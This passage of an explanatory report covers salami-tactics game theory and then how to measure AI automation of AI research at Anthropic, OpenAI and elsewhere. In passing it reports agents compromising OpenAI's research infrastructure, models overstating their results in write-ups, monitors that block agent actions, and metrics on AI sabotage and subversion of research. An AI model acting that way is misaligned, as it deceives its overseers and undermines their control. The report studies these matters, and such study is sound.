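But looking ahead can also be a reason to act sooner. The simple rule ignores what a challenger with limited aims might take before stopping. In the front-loaded campaign, the figures for p imply a one-in-three chance that the defender will lose the first slice, worth 50. Counting such partial losses raises the defender's expected loss at the first stage from 10 to about 23, enough to justify a response. At the second stage the expected loss is 19.3, too low to justify one, and it falls further after that. This defender should therefore respond at the first stage or not at all, even though the chance that the challenger would go to the end is only one in ten.

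*When to Appease and When to Punish* (Levine and Ohanian, 2024) examines the value of waiting in a two-period game. The challenger can make a small attack and then a larger one, so most of the losses come later. Some challengers will make the first attack whatever the defender threatens, but will then try to stop. Punishing them for it would waste effort.

If the challenger has no doubts about the defender's strength, the defender's best plan is to leave the first attack unpunished and threaten to punish the second severely enough to cancel the gain from both. An opportunistic challenger then stays out from the start, provided that the defender would suffer for backing out of its threat. If the challenger does have doubts, it may be best for a strong defender to punish the first attack to show its strength. A weak defender lets the first attack pass and is then attacked again. Letting a small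 step pass can therefore be a sign of strength or of weakness. Levine and Ohanian's example of a challenger that stopped is Turkey, which invaded Cyprus in 1974 but did not go on to attack Greece or the Greek part of the island.

In this game, the defender can punish the second attack as easily as the first. The defender would have much less reason to wait if the second attack might leave it unable to respond.

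*Uncertainty, Shifting Power, and Appeasement*, by the political scientist Robert Powell (1996), models a defender that grows weaker while it waits. Powell bases the model on Britain in the 1930s. A declining state does not know whether a rising state's aims are limited. It would rather make concessions than go to war over limited aims, but if the aims are unlimited, it would rather fight, and the sooner the better. Standing firm early would let it fight from a stronger position, but with a higher chance that the war was unnecessary. In equilibrium, where neither state can do better by changing only its own strategy, the declining state generally makes a series of concessions.

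The same difficulty would appear in the simple model as a rising K, the cost of responding. If K rose from 20 to 30, 50 and 60 over the four stages, it would always exceed the expected loss in the back-loaded campaign, so the defender would never act.

A defender may also worry that letting one challenge pass will encourage other challengers. Treisman (2004) thinks this common argument against appeasement is far too strong, because a defender with limited resources may do better to let one pass than to exhaust itself and have nothing left for the next.

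### Concessions without any uncertainty

In all these examples, the defender hesitates partly because it is unsure what the challenger wants. The political scientist James Fearon shows in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (1996) that a defender may give way even if it knows. In his model, two states repeatedly divide a territory, with no fixed end. In each period, the first state imposes a new division as a fait accompli, and the second either accepts it or goes to war. War harms both states and eliminates one of them. Each state's chance of winning depends on how much territory it held before the latest change, so a state that gives up land now will be weaker if it has to fight later.

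The defender gives way even though both states know all of this. The challenger can always find a division that the defender is just willing to accept rather than go to war. In Fearon's words, a state cannot credibly threaten war "over a small enough piece of salami". The challenger in effect sets the pace of its campaign so that resisting is never quite worthwhile.

The size of the slice has a simple formula when the odds of winning equal the share of territory and each extra bit of land is worth the same to the defender. In each period the first state takes

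c(1 − δ)²

where c is the defender's cost of war, in units that make the whole territory worth 1 per period, and δ is the weight it gives to the next period compared with the present one. If c is 2 and δ is 0.9, each slice is 2% of the territory, and a defender that starts with half of it disappears after 25 periods. If δ is 0.99, each slice is only 0.02%, and the process takes 2,500 periods. A patient defender resists larger slices because it cares more about the later consequences, but it still loses everything in the end.

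This outcome depends on how much strength each gain brings. If extra territory adds only a little to a state's chances in war, the concessions usually lead to a stable division and then stop. If it adds a lot, the state that started with less is eliminated or nearly so.

The process also depends on the challenger being able to cut slices as thinly as it likes. If the territory comes in indivisible pieces and the challenger would rather fight than accept the present division, a sufficiently patient defender will go to war rather than give up any piece, however small. War can also break out if a single step would bring a sudden jump in power. Fearon's example is a river between two capitals. A state that lets its rival cross may be open to rapid conquest, and the rival cannot credibly promise not to use the advantage. The defender may therefore fight over a strip of riverbank that would be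 worth little elsewhere.

The model gives the defender only two choices, accepting a loss or fighting a war of elimination, and leaves out the milder measures on an escalation ladder. It also assumes that both states give the same weight to the future. Maass notes in *Salami Tactics* that, according to Thomas Chadefaux, bargaining over the sources of power can lead to war when states weigh the future differently.

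*Explaining peace during long and rapid power shifts* (Frendem, Joseph and Spaniel, 2025) gives another reason slow change can lead to war. In its model, the rising state has to pay for each increase in its strength, and these costs mount up over a long series of increases. The declining state may therefore prefer to fight now, even if each shift is small and neither side is uncertain about anything. The two sides can also reach a grand bargain, in which the declining state makes a generous offer and threatens war if the other continues to arm. The prospect of many small steps can thus be enough for the declining state to fight or threaten war before any dramatic step occurs.

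### The puzzle of the heap

Salami tactics resemble the sorites paradox, an ancient Greek puzzle named after the word for heap. One grain of sand is not a heap, and adding one grain to something that is not a heap does not seem to make it one. But if adding a grain never makes a heap, a million grains are not a heap either. That conclusion is plainly false, yet nobody can say which grain made the difference.

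Slantchev imagines a military version in which the Soviet Union sends advisers, then tanks, then a division toward West Berlin. Each time it has a reason why the move is not an invasion, and by the end it holds the city.

The sorites paradox concerns when a description becomes true, whereas a defender has to decide what to do. The simple model contains no vague terms. The defender knows the current stage and its losses so far, and in the front-loaded campaign the rule still gives it no reason to act. A precise definition of "invasion" would not change any of those numbers.

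A defender can also cope with a good deal of vagueness if the numbers are favourable. If it cannot tell whether it is at the second or third stage of the back-loaded campaign, its expected loss is either 27 or 45, so under the simple rule it should respond either way. If it cannot tell the first stage from the second and thinks them equally likely, the average is 18.5 and it should wait. After one more step it will be at the second or third stage and should respond, so it loses at most one slice because of the vagueness.

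People often choose a stopping point on a smooth scale. A government can set a speed limit of 100 kilometres an hour without believing that driving at 101 is a different kind of act. It needs a limit somewhere within a reasonable range, and it loses little by choosing one speed over a neighbouring one because they are almost equally dangerous. A defender can reason in the same way. If allowing one more step makes hardly any difference, the defender also loses little by stopping one step earlier.

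It is harder to convince the challenger that the defender will enforce a limit chosen in this way. The step just past the line is not worth a war in itself, as in Altman's example of a 20% limit on uranium enrichment. The defender needs another reason to respond, and announcing the limit can help provide one, because a challenger that knowingly crosses an announced line reveals more about its intentions than one that drifts past an unmarked point. If crossing such a line at the second stage of the front-loaded campaign raised p to 0.5 instead of 0.3, the expected loss would be 25, and the defender would respond.

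According to Slantchev, American troops in Western Europe had a similar effect during the Cold War. They could not have defeated the Red Army in a land war, but the Soviets could have got past them only with a force so large that its purpose would have been obvious. The deaths of tens of thousands of Americans would also have compelled the United States to fight, even if it cared little about Europe. He thinks their presence discouraged the Soviet Union from testing American resolve in Europe, but that the same method did not work elsewhere.

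## What the reported shares of automation measure

A government trying to judge how close a rival's laboratory is to an intelligence recursion depends heavily on what the laboratory chooses to publish. *When AI Builds AI*, a report by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes these releases as patchy and voluntary, and the existing evidence as insufficient for measuring or forecasting the automation of AI research.

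The figures that do appear measure different things, and some can rise a long way while the pace of research changes little. Five measures are easy to confuse, and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has given a figure for each of them in 2026:

- Code share is the fraction of new or merged code that AI writes. (Engineers merge code when they add it to the company's shared code base.) Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts it at more than 80% in May.
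- Code output per person is the amount of code an engineer adds in a given time, compared with an earlier period. According to the same article, it was eight times its 2024 level in the second quarter.
- The share of tasks led by AI is the fraction of research and development work that AI mostly does itself while a person supervises. It was about 26% in August, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026).
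- Researcher uplift is the factor by which AI tools multiply one researcher's effective output. In a March poll of 130 people from Anthropic's research teams, the median estimate was about four. Anthropic expects that the true figure was somewhat lower.
- Overall research speed-up is the factor by which AI tools multiply the pace of a laboratory's AI progress, given its computing power. Anthropic's August risk report called its research significantly faster with AI, but the company did not yet believe it was twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

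So AI can write most of a laboratory's code, and engineers can produce eight times as much code as before, while research moves less than twice as fast as it did.

Of these measures, the share of code written by AI is the least informative about pace. If AI writes 90% of the code, output per person may have risen tenfold, with engineers writing as much by hand as before and AI adding nine times that amount. But output may also not have risen at all, if AI is writing nine-tenths of the same total.

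The share also depends on which code is counted. Anthropic's 80% covers lines merged into production that the company can trace to Claude. Its leaders have publicly estimated 90% or more, but their estimate includes scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure may be an underestimate, because the tracing has gaps and some of the remaining lines come from other automatic tools.

Writing the code is also different from deciding what to build. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming tool. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it.

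Code output per person measures volume, but it counts useful and useless lines alike. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real productivity gain. Part of the increase is work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude produced more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that this would have taken a person four years, but no one would have spent that long on it, so the fixes did not advance Anthropic's research by four years.

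### Epoch AI's scale

Counting tasks instead of lines of code includes the parts of research that involve no coding. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides the work of a frontier laboratory into six categories and more than sixty tasks. The idea comes from O\*NET, a US database that describes about 1,000 occupations but is too coarse to be much help here. One of its tasks for computer scientists is analysing problems to develop solutions involving hardware and software. The new list has more specific tasks, such as watching a training run for signs of trouble.

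Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, rates each task from 0 to 5 according to how far current systems automate it:

| Level | Name | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not used | Nothing useful | All of the work |
| 1 | Marginal | Helps now and then with looking things up, brainstorming or polishing text | The work, in the same way as before |
| 2 | Assists | Noticeably speeds up or improves parts of the task | Most of the driving, and a review of everything |
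| 3 | Collaborates | Large parts of the task, under close direction | Make the decisions and fit the pieces together |
| 4 | Leads | Most of the task from start to finish, given a high-level request | Supervise, correct the course and approve the result |
| 5 | Autonomous | The whole task | Little or nothing |

The top two levels, "leads" (level 4) and "autonomous", differ in whether a person still supervises and approves the work. AI might do 95% of a task at either level, and it takes some judgement to decide when human supervision has ended. A researcher who checks every result clearly keeps a task at level 4, but quick approval of everything after a glance might count as "little" human involvement.

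Epoch AI acknowledges that its ratings are quite subjective. The list may also become outdated. For example, AI systems doing research may not need to write memos for one another, and they may make progress in ways that do not resemble human research.

Anthropic used the scale for its 26% figure. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that laboratories publish three kinds of data, and the figure belongs to one of them. According to IT之家, the company drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 categories at the finest level. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level. None of the work reached level 5, but more than 90% was at level 3 or above.

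Roughly 64% of the work is at level 3 (90% minus 26%). If a somewhat better model moved all of it up just one level, to level 4, the share of tasks led by AI would jump from 26% to about 90%. The share could also stay flat for months while AI took over more and more of each level 3 task. A sudden rise in the share is therefore weak evidence that research has suddenly sped up.

### Why a high code share can mean a modest speed-up

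Suppose a piece of research takes ten hours, five of them spent on coding. If AI removes 90% of the coding time, half an hour of coding remains and the job takes five and a half hours, so output per hour rises 1.8 times. If AI removes 99% of the coding time, three minutes of coding remain and output per hour rises about 2.0 times. Even instant coding could not raise output per hour more than 2.0 times, because the other five hours of work remain.

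The parts of a process that have not sped up limit the pace of the whole, a principle computer scientists call Amdahl's law. This has already happened at Anthropic, where engineers now produce so much code that human review has become a bottleneck.

The same arithmetic gives a very different picture when AI can do every kind of task. If AI does a share s of all the work in negligible time, and people do the rest at their old pace, the speed-up is

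1/(1 − s)

This is 2 when s is 50%, 10 when it is 90% and 100 when it is 99%. Automating the first half of the work only doubles the pace. Going from 98% to 99% also doubles it, from 50 to 100 times the original pace, because it halves the work left for people. On this formula, most of the acceleration comes at the end, as in the back-loaded campaign in the earlier example.

But the formula fails because research also needs computing power. A two-week training run still takes two weeks even if AI wrote its code in a minute. If a fifth of a project's time is spent waiting for such runs, fully automating everything else makes the project at most five times as fast. Running more AI researchers in parallel does not remove the limit, because they all share the same chips.

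Better researchers can partly make up for scarce chips by choosing smaller or more informative experiments. One rough formula, which the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt has suggested, allows for this:

overall speed-up = (labour speed-up)^0.55 × (increase in computing power)^0.45

The exponents add up to 1, so doubling both the pace of labour and the computing power doubles the pace of progress. Doubling the pace of labour alone raises the pace of progress by only 46%. With computing power held fixed, researchers who work 10 times as fast make progress 3.5 times as fast, and those who work 100 times as fast make progress about 13 times as fast. The last steps of automation still speed up progress the most, but by much less than 1/(1 − s) implies.

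### From eightfold code output to research pace

In a July 2026 note, Thomas Kwa of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, used these ideas to estimate the serial researcher uplift implied by Anthropic's eightfold code output. An uplift of 2 means that AI helps as much as making every researcher work twice as fast, which would usually help more than having twice as many researchers. The note gives Kwa's own view, and some colleagues at METR disagree with it.

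The basic model treats a researcher's output as a product of code and everything else, such as thinking, writing and planning experiments. Economists call this a Cobb-Douglas function:

output = (code)^β × (other work)^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If AI multiplies code output by M and leaves other work unchanged, researcher uplift is

U = M^β

Kwa sets β at one half, roughly the median of the values people gave when asked what was reasonable. When M is 8, uplift is the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

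This is more than the limit of 2 in the ten-hour example, though coding is half the job in both. In that example, every piece of research needs a fixed amount of code. Once coding is instant, a researcher finishes twice as many pieces and so produces at most twice as much code. Under that assumption, code output could rise eightfold only if the new lines were worth less than the old ones. Kwa instead assumes that researchers respond to faster coding by using more code in each project, and that the extra code is useful, though with diminishing returns. Whether the estimate is right depends largely on whether that extra code is useful.

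Kwa converts uplift to overall pace using Greenblatt's formula, with computing power held fixed. An uplift of 2.83 gives an overall speed-up of 2.83^0.55, or about 1.8. Doubling the overall pace would take an uplift of about 3.5, which in the basic model requires a little over twelve times as much code. Eightfold code output is therefore consistent with Anthropic's statement that its research pace had not doubled. Kwa can only suggest that this explains why output grew so much more than pace, because Anthropic has not published the method behind its own estimate.

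Holding computing power fixed isolates the contribution of AI tools, but a rival would also have to account for growth in computing power. Kwa estimates that it triples every year, which by itself multiplies effective research input by about 1.6 a year. If a laboratory had eight times as much computing power in two years and an uplift of 3.5, its research would be about five times as fast, with AI tools accounting for only a doubling.

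### How much the extra code is worth

The estimate treats each new line as equal to an old one, and Kwa gives three plausible reasons why that may be too generous.

The first is verbosity, since AI may use more lines for the same task. In early 2025, METR ran a trial that randomly assigned software tasks to be done with or without AI. Ten developers completed tasks of both kinds, and their code was somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as long when they could use AI. Kwa uses a central value of 1.83 but calls it "sketchy", since the sample is tiny and the models are old. Dividing 8 by 1.83 gives 4.4 times as much code, which implies an uplift of about 2.1 and an overall speed-up of about 1.5.

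Researchers may also write code that works but hardly matters. At METR, people have built a web tool to display how the tasks in a project depend on one another, and have redone a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check. Someone who spends their time sensibly and can produce such code 25 times as fast as by hand would only do so if each line were worth at least 1/25 of a line of core code. That minimum is very low, so a large volume of such code would inflate the count.

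Researchers may also spend more time coding than is good for their research, because directing an AI system can be more fun than writing a plan or reading results. They are poor judges of what helps them. In the same trial, developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down by about 20%. Kwa attributes part of that error to inexperience with the tools, which would not apply at Anthropic.

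A more detailed version of the model separates routine code from high-stakes code, which AI presumably speeds up less. It gives an uplift of 2.3 to 2.7, or 1.8 to 2.1 after the correction for verbosity. But the model includes no speedup for work other than coding. If AI made that work 1.3 times as fast, the basic estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2. Taking all this into account, Kwa estimates an uplift of about 2.5.

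Kwa's colleague Nate Rush gives more weight to the doubts. If AI code is 1.5 times as verbose and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5-fold than eightfold, and Rush thinks the argument then fails. In the basic model, a 2.5-fold increase gives an uplift of 1.6 and an overall speed-up of 1.3. Both researchers use the same public figure, but their disagreement over what a line of code is worth spans most of the range between a slight acceleration and a near-doubling.

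### Forty-five times as much code

In November 2026 Anthropic published a much higher figure in the amended prospectus for its stock market listing. Its engineers contributed on average more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, as quoted in Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026).

Putting 45 into the basic model gives an uplift of about 6.7 and an overall speed-up of about 2.85. Correcting for verbosity lowers the increase in code to 24.6 times, the uplift to 5.0 and the speed-up to about 2.4. Both speed-ups are well above a doubling, but they deserve much less confidence than the results for eightfold output.

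One reason is that the basic model fixes how easily code can stand in for other work. Kwa also uses a more general model in which this ease, called the elasticity of substitution (σ), can vary. When σ is low, more of one is of little use without more of the other, and when it is high, one can easily replace the other. The basic model sets σ to 1, but nobody knows the true value for AI research.

At eightfold output, the value of σ hardly affects the uplift, because a larger gain in coding productivity goes with a smaller share of time spent coding. If σ is 0.5, researchers respond to faster coding by moving their time to other work. They spend 17% of it on coding, so each hour of coding must produce about 23 times as much as before to account for the output. If σ is 2, they spend 83% of their time on coding, and each hour produces about five times as much as before.

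At 45 times the output they do not. The table applies Kwa's formulas to both figures, with β still at one half:

| σ | Uplift, 8 times the code | Overall speed-up | Uplift, 45 times the code | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.75 | 1.74 | 3.7 | 2.05 |
| 1 | 2.83 | 1.77 | 6.7 | 2.85 |
| 2 | 2.91 | 1.80 | 12.2 | 3.96 |

The estimate is stable at eight because of a coincidence in the mathematics. Raising σ has two opposite effects on the uplift that one infers from a given code output. It implies a smaller gain per hour of coding, which lowers the estimate, and it makes extra code more valuable, which raises it. Near σ = 1, the proportional change in uplift for each unit of σ is roughly

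β(1 − β) × [(ln M)²/2 − ln M]

where ln is the natural logarithm. The two terms in the brackets cancel when ln M is 2, which happens when M is about 7.4. At eight the whole expression is only 0.02. At 45 it is 0.86, about forty times as large.

The extreme rows for 45 are not very plausible, since they imply that engineers spend either 4% or 96% of their time coding. Uplift is between 4.8 and 9.4 if the true share lies between 17% and 83%, the range that σ from 0.5 to 2 implies at eightfold output. The upper estimate is still about twice the lower one, whereas the same range of time shares gave 2.75 to 2.91 before.

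The choice of β also matters more at the higher output. Raising β from 0.4 to 0.6 increases the uplift from 2.3 to 3.5 at eightfold output, and from 4.6 to 9.8 at 45-fold output. So even the earlier estimate was robust only to σ, and Kwa notes that a more thorough analysis should also vary β.

A bigger doubt is that the 45-fold and eightfold figures may not count the same thing. The eightfold figure covers code that engineers merged, while the 45-fold figure covers code they contributed to the code base, which may be a broader category. If the two are comparable, output per engineer grew more than fivefold from one quarter to the next. Extending the trend in July, Kwa expected output per engineer to have reached a little over ten times the old level by the end of June. A jump that far above the trend could mean that engineers have started to let AI produce large amounts of code that no one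 reads. Verbosity measured on the models of early 2025 would be a poor guide to how verbose that code is.

Anthropic's own judgement of its pace also fits badly with a speed-up of 2.85. In August, midway through the quarter, the company did not believe that its research was twice as fast. In the basic model, the speed-up is below two only if the line count overstates useful output by a factor of more than 3.6. Rush's discounts amount to a factor of three, which would leave the speed-up at about 2.1. Anthropic's judgement may also have been out of date. According to Europa Press, the prospectus warns that data on pace arrive late, so the company may recognise a marked acceleration only after it has happened.

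METR's evaluators saw confidential evidence for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but much of it had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic remained very uncertain. Anthropic redacted most of the confidential evidence from the published version. A foreign government would normally have less evidence than either organisation.

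### Metrics beyond code

Part of the difficulty is that lines of code are easy to count and other things are not. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose fourteen metrics that companies, governments and outside researchers could track:

- Five come from experiments: how well AI performs on research tasks; how AI alone compares with people and with mixed teams; how often oversight catches an AI system told to sabotage research; how prone AI systems are to misbehave; and how quickly the computing power needed for a given level of performance falls.
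- Two come from surveys: what staff say about their use of AI and its effect on their productivity, and how far AI shapes high-stakes decisions such as launching a training run.
- Three come from daily operations: how researchers spend their time, how many defects turn up in AI-produced work under different levels of review, and how often AI systems try to subvert the research.
- Four come from the organisation's records: the number of researchers and the spread of their performance, how computing power is divided among activities, its share of research spending, and which actions AI systems may take without human approval.

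Data on how researchers spend their time would help most with the 45-fold figure. The model would give an uplift of 6.7 if Anthropic's engineers still spent half their time coding, and 4.8 if that share had fallen to 17%. Someone would still have to decide whether directing an AI system and reviewing its work count as coding. Chan and colleagues suggest recording them separately.

Several of the other metrics can change for reasons unrelated to automation. A laboratory that spends more on chips relative to salaries may be replacing researchers with AI, or it may be paying for a larger training run. The number of researchers may even rise as automation advances, because each person becomes more valuable as long as some essential task still needs a human. A somewhat clearer sign of automation is growth in the share of computing power used to run AI systems inside the company, especially relative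 to the share that serves customers, but companies regard that information as highly sensitive.

Chan and colleagues also warn that many of the metrics record automation only after it has happened, and that their relationship to the pace of progress may be far from linear. A laboratory could automate nearly all its tasks and gain little speed, because the work still has to wait for a few people to choose the direction of research. If AI then took over that choice, progress could accelerate dramatically while the metrics barely moved. By the simple formula, a rise of one percentage point in the share of tasks automated, from 98% to 99%, doubles the pace of research.

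## What laboratories reported between 2024 and 2026

Companies first reported automation as the share of their code that AI wrote. In October 2024, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. At the time, AI systems mostly supplied short pieces of code to programmers as they worked.

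In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that he expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within a year. He said a programmer would still have to decide what to build and settle the overall design.

Before Claude Code appeared as a research preview in February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code merged at Amodei's company, Anthropic. Claude's share was a little over 80% in May 2026. Anthropic reported more than 90% for September 2026, a year after the six months in Amodei's forecast ended. That figure appears in the company's S-1, the prospectus for its stock market listing, according to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026).

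According to a guess in a blog post from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of the code.

Other laboratories reported similar shares in 2026. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites reports that AI generated 75% of new code at Google and 80% at OpenAI. Google's share had tripled since 2024, but Pichai described the human role almost as he had then, with engineers approving AI-generated code.

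Approval can involve much less attention than it used to. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Another OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, recalled that people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. These are individual remarks, but they fit how Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, described Anthropic. In July 2026 he placed the company on the third step of his own scale of AI adoption, where people oversee an automated process and step in only for exceptions. Anthropic was pushing toward the fourth step, where Claude starts most of the agents (AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own) and people steer hundreds or thousands of them by stating what they want.

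According to Anthropic, the amount of code per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude could write and run code instead of only suggesting lines, and rose faster in 2026, when models could work alone for longer. It was eight times its 2024 level in the second quarter of 2026 and, 金融界 reports, more than 45 times the 2024 level in the third. By then engineers mainly directed and reviewed the work, and one employee had not written any code for about five months.

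### Research tasks that Claude leads

IT之家 reported that Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work and approved the results.

Supervision on this scale relies heavily on machines. Anthropic released data on its oversight of agents in September, along with the 26% figure. Its agents made more than a billion decisions in August. According to IT之家, an automatic monitor checked actions before the agents carried them out and blocked about one in 47,000. Another monitor reviewed completed work and flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which roughly the 50 most urgent went to a person. People check more than those 50, because researchers also see the results of the tasks they have requested.

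The rise from less than 1% to 26% has encouraged forecasts. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026; RSI stands for recursive self-improvement) quotes the writer Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's data. Todd expects Claude to be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and thinks nearly full automation is plausible by the end of that year.

The February and August values are consistent with very different futures. If the share keeps rising by about four percentage points a month, Claude will lead half of the work in February 2027 and all of it a year later. If the share instead keeps multiplying by about 1.7 each month, Claude will lead all of the work by mid-November 2026. Growth has to slow as the share approaches 100%, but the two values don't show when. People would still be approving the results even if Claude led all of the work.

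### The experiments in *When AI builds itself*

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* addresses how well AI would do with less human involvement, which figures on how a company works don't measure. It rates Claude as equal to or better than skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but well behind them at choosing which goals to pursue.

The clearest evidence on carrying out experiments comes from a test that Anthropic repeats with every new model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The size of the gain depends on how inefficient the original code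 was, so the result does not mean that real training would become 52 times as fast. Comparing models with each other and with people is more informative. People set both the goal and the measure of success beforehand.

People left much more of the work to Claude in a project on weak-to-strong supervision, which asks whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. This matters for safety because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The task has a floor, which is how well the weak supervisor performs by itself, and a ceiling, which is how well the strong model performs after training on correct answers. Researchers score a method by how much of the gap between them it recovers. If the floor were 60 points and the ceiling 80, a method that brought the strong model to 70 would recover half the gap.

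Two human researchers recovered roughly 23% of the gap in about a week, while a group of Claude agents recovered 97%. The agents proposed hypotheses, designed and ran every experiment, and shared their findings with one another. They worked for a total of 800 hours and used about $18,000 of computing power, or roughly $22 an hour.

The comparison with the two researchers favors the agents, which worked 800 hours to the researchers' combined 80. The agents' result also did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, which gave the agents a number to improve. But a laboratory can pay for 800 hours of agent work far more easily than it can hire ten times as many researchers, so an advantage that comes partly from long hours is still useful.

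Anthropic then tried to measure research judgement, using sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers had worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked out 129 moments at which the researcher had taken a detour before getting back on track. It gave various Claude models the work up to each moment and had them propose a next step. A separate Claude, which was given the outcome of the session, judged whether the model's next step or the researcher's was better. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

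With 129 cases, each of these percentages could be off by about nine points through chance. The earlier result can't be distinguished from 50%, while the later one is clearly above it. But Anthropic chose these moments because the human's decision was poor. In the same test on 127 moments when the human's next move was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

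Combining these two results gives an estimate of how a model would do over a whole project. Suppose a tenth of a researcher's decisions were detours and the rest were strong. A model that had the better idea in 64% of the detours and 20% of the strong decisions would have the better idea about 24% of the time overall. It would have the better idea more than half the time only if more than about two-thirds of the researcher's decisions were detours. The test therefore shows that models are getting better at spotting mistakes, but it gives little support to the idea that they could already direct research better than the people at Anthropic do.

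Claude also needs less help in everyday use. On the most open-ended coding tasks, it succeeded without correction 76% of the time in May 2026, up from about 26% six months earlier, though a Claude model judged these results too. In one case, an upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers with very little explanation, and in about two hours Claude traced the crashes to an obscure debugging setting and confirmed a fix. Anthropic estimates that this would normally have taken two or three days.

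*When AI builds itself* argues that this sort of ability may matter more than research judgement. Ideas that transform the field come years apart, and most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If that is right, AI could speed up research a great deal even if people still chose the direction.

### OpenAI's research intern

In autumn 2025, OpenAI announced that it aimed to have an automated research intern by September 2026. By "intern" it means a system that works under a person's direction and can complete clearly specified pieces of research, some of them big enough to occupy a skilled researcher for a few days. OpenAI declared this goal met in *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September. It now aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

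At the start of 2026 the typical OpenAI researcher used coding agents only modestly. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 worth a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth were using more than $7,000 worth. Until June, agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked. By mid-August the research organisation was running agents for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. An hour of an agent's time may be worth much more or much less than an hour of a researcher's.

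The number of experiments per researcher was also the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. The company cautions that its computing power had grown considerably over the same period, which would have allowed more experiments even without agents.

OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by kind of work, using Epoch AI's list of research tasks. In January, most of the output was code for research and infrastructure. By August, the amount had grown in every category, especially technical help and monitoring training runs. Several teams had held office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. High-level planning was still a minimal part of the agents' output.

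Over half of agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention, and more complex tasks needed more steering. OpenAI's definition of an intern allows for this, because an intern works under direction. The company could therefore meet its target with a system that usually needed help to get through a day's work.

People at OpenAI still set research priorities, judged which ideas and results to pursue, and decided whether to enlarge, pause or release a system. In July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company temporarily shut down the service it used for training and paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In August it restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. Over the following week, the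 computing power that researchers devoted to models of that class fell by 59%, but they moved about 85% of the difference to other models, so the restriction did little to reduce the total amount of training.

The 2028 target is later than some forecasts. In early 2026, Amodei thought AI might be only one or two years away from building its next generation by itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as making this goal, "closing the loop", the core of the business plan. On this reading, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it does not get there, which gives it a commercial reason to keep automating whatever any government thinks.

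### Research that AI could not yet do

Tests by outside researchers were less favourable to AI than the laboratories' own. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents two research questions that people had already studied in unpublished work. The agents did all of the engineering, but the researchers who had done that work reviewed the results and rejected both.

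Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published in October 2026, asked models to invent a way of training AI as good as one that people had recently devised and that the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models also overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew about the human method, so their scores are poor evidence that they can invent one.

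These results look very different from the 97% in Anthropic's project, although both tasks were scored numerically. One reason may be that Anthropic's agents had to beat two people who had spent a week on the problem, while Epoch AI's models had to match a method that had succeeded. The test shows that these models could not replace the best human ideas, but it does not show that they were worse than an ordinary researcher, since many researchers with the same budget would presumably also have failed to match that method.

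The overstated write-ups may matter more in practice. Researchers who have to check every result an AI system reports lose some of the time it saved. If they stop checking, a laboratory can seem to be automating its research faster than it is.

### The pace of progress in late 2026
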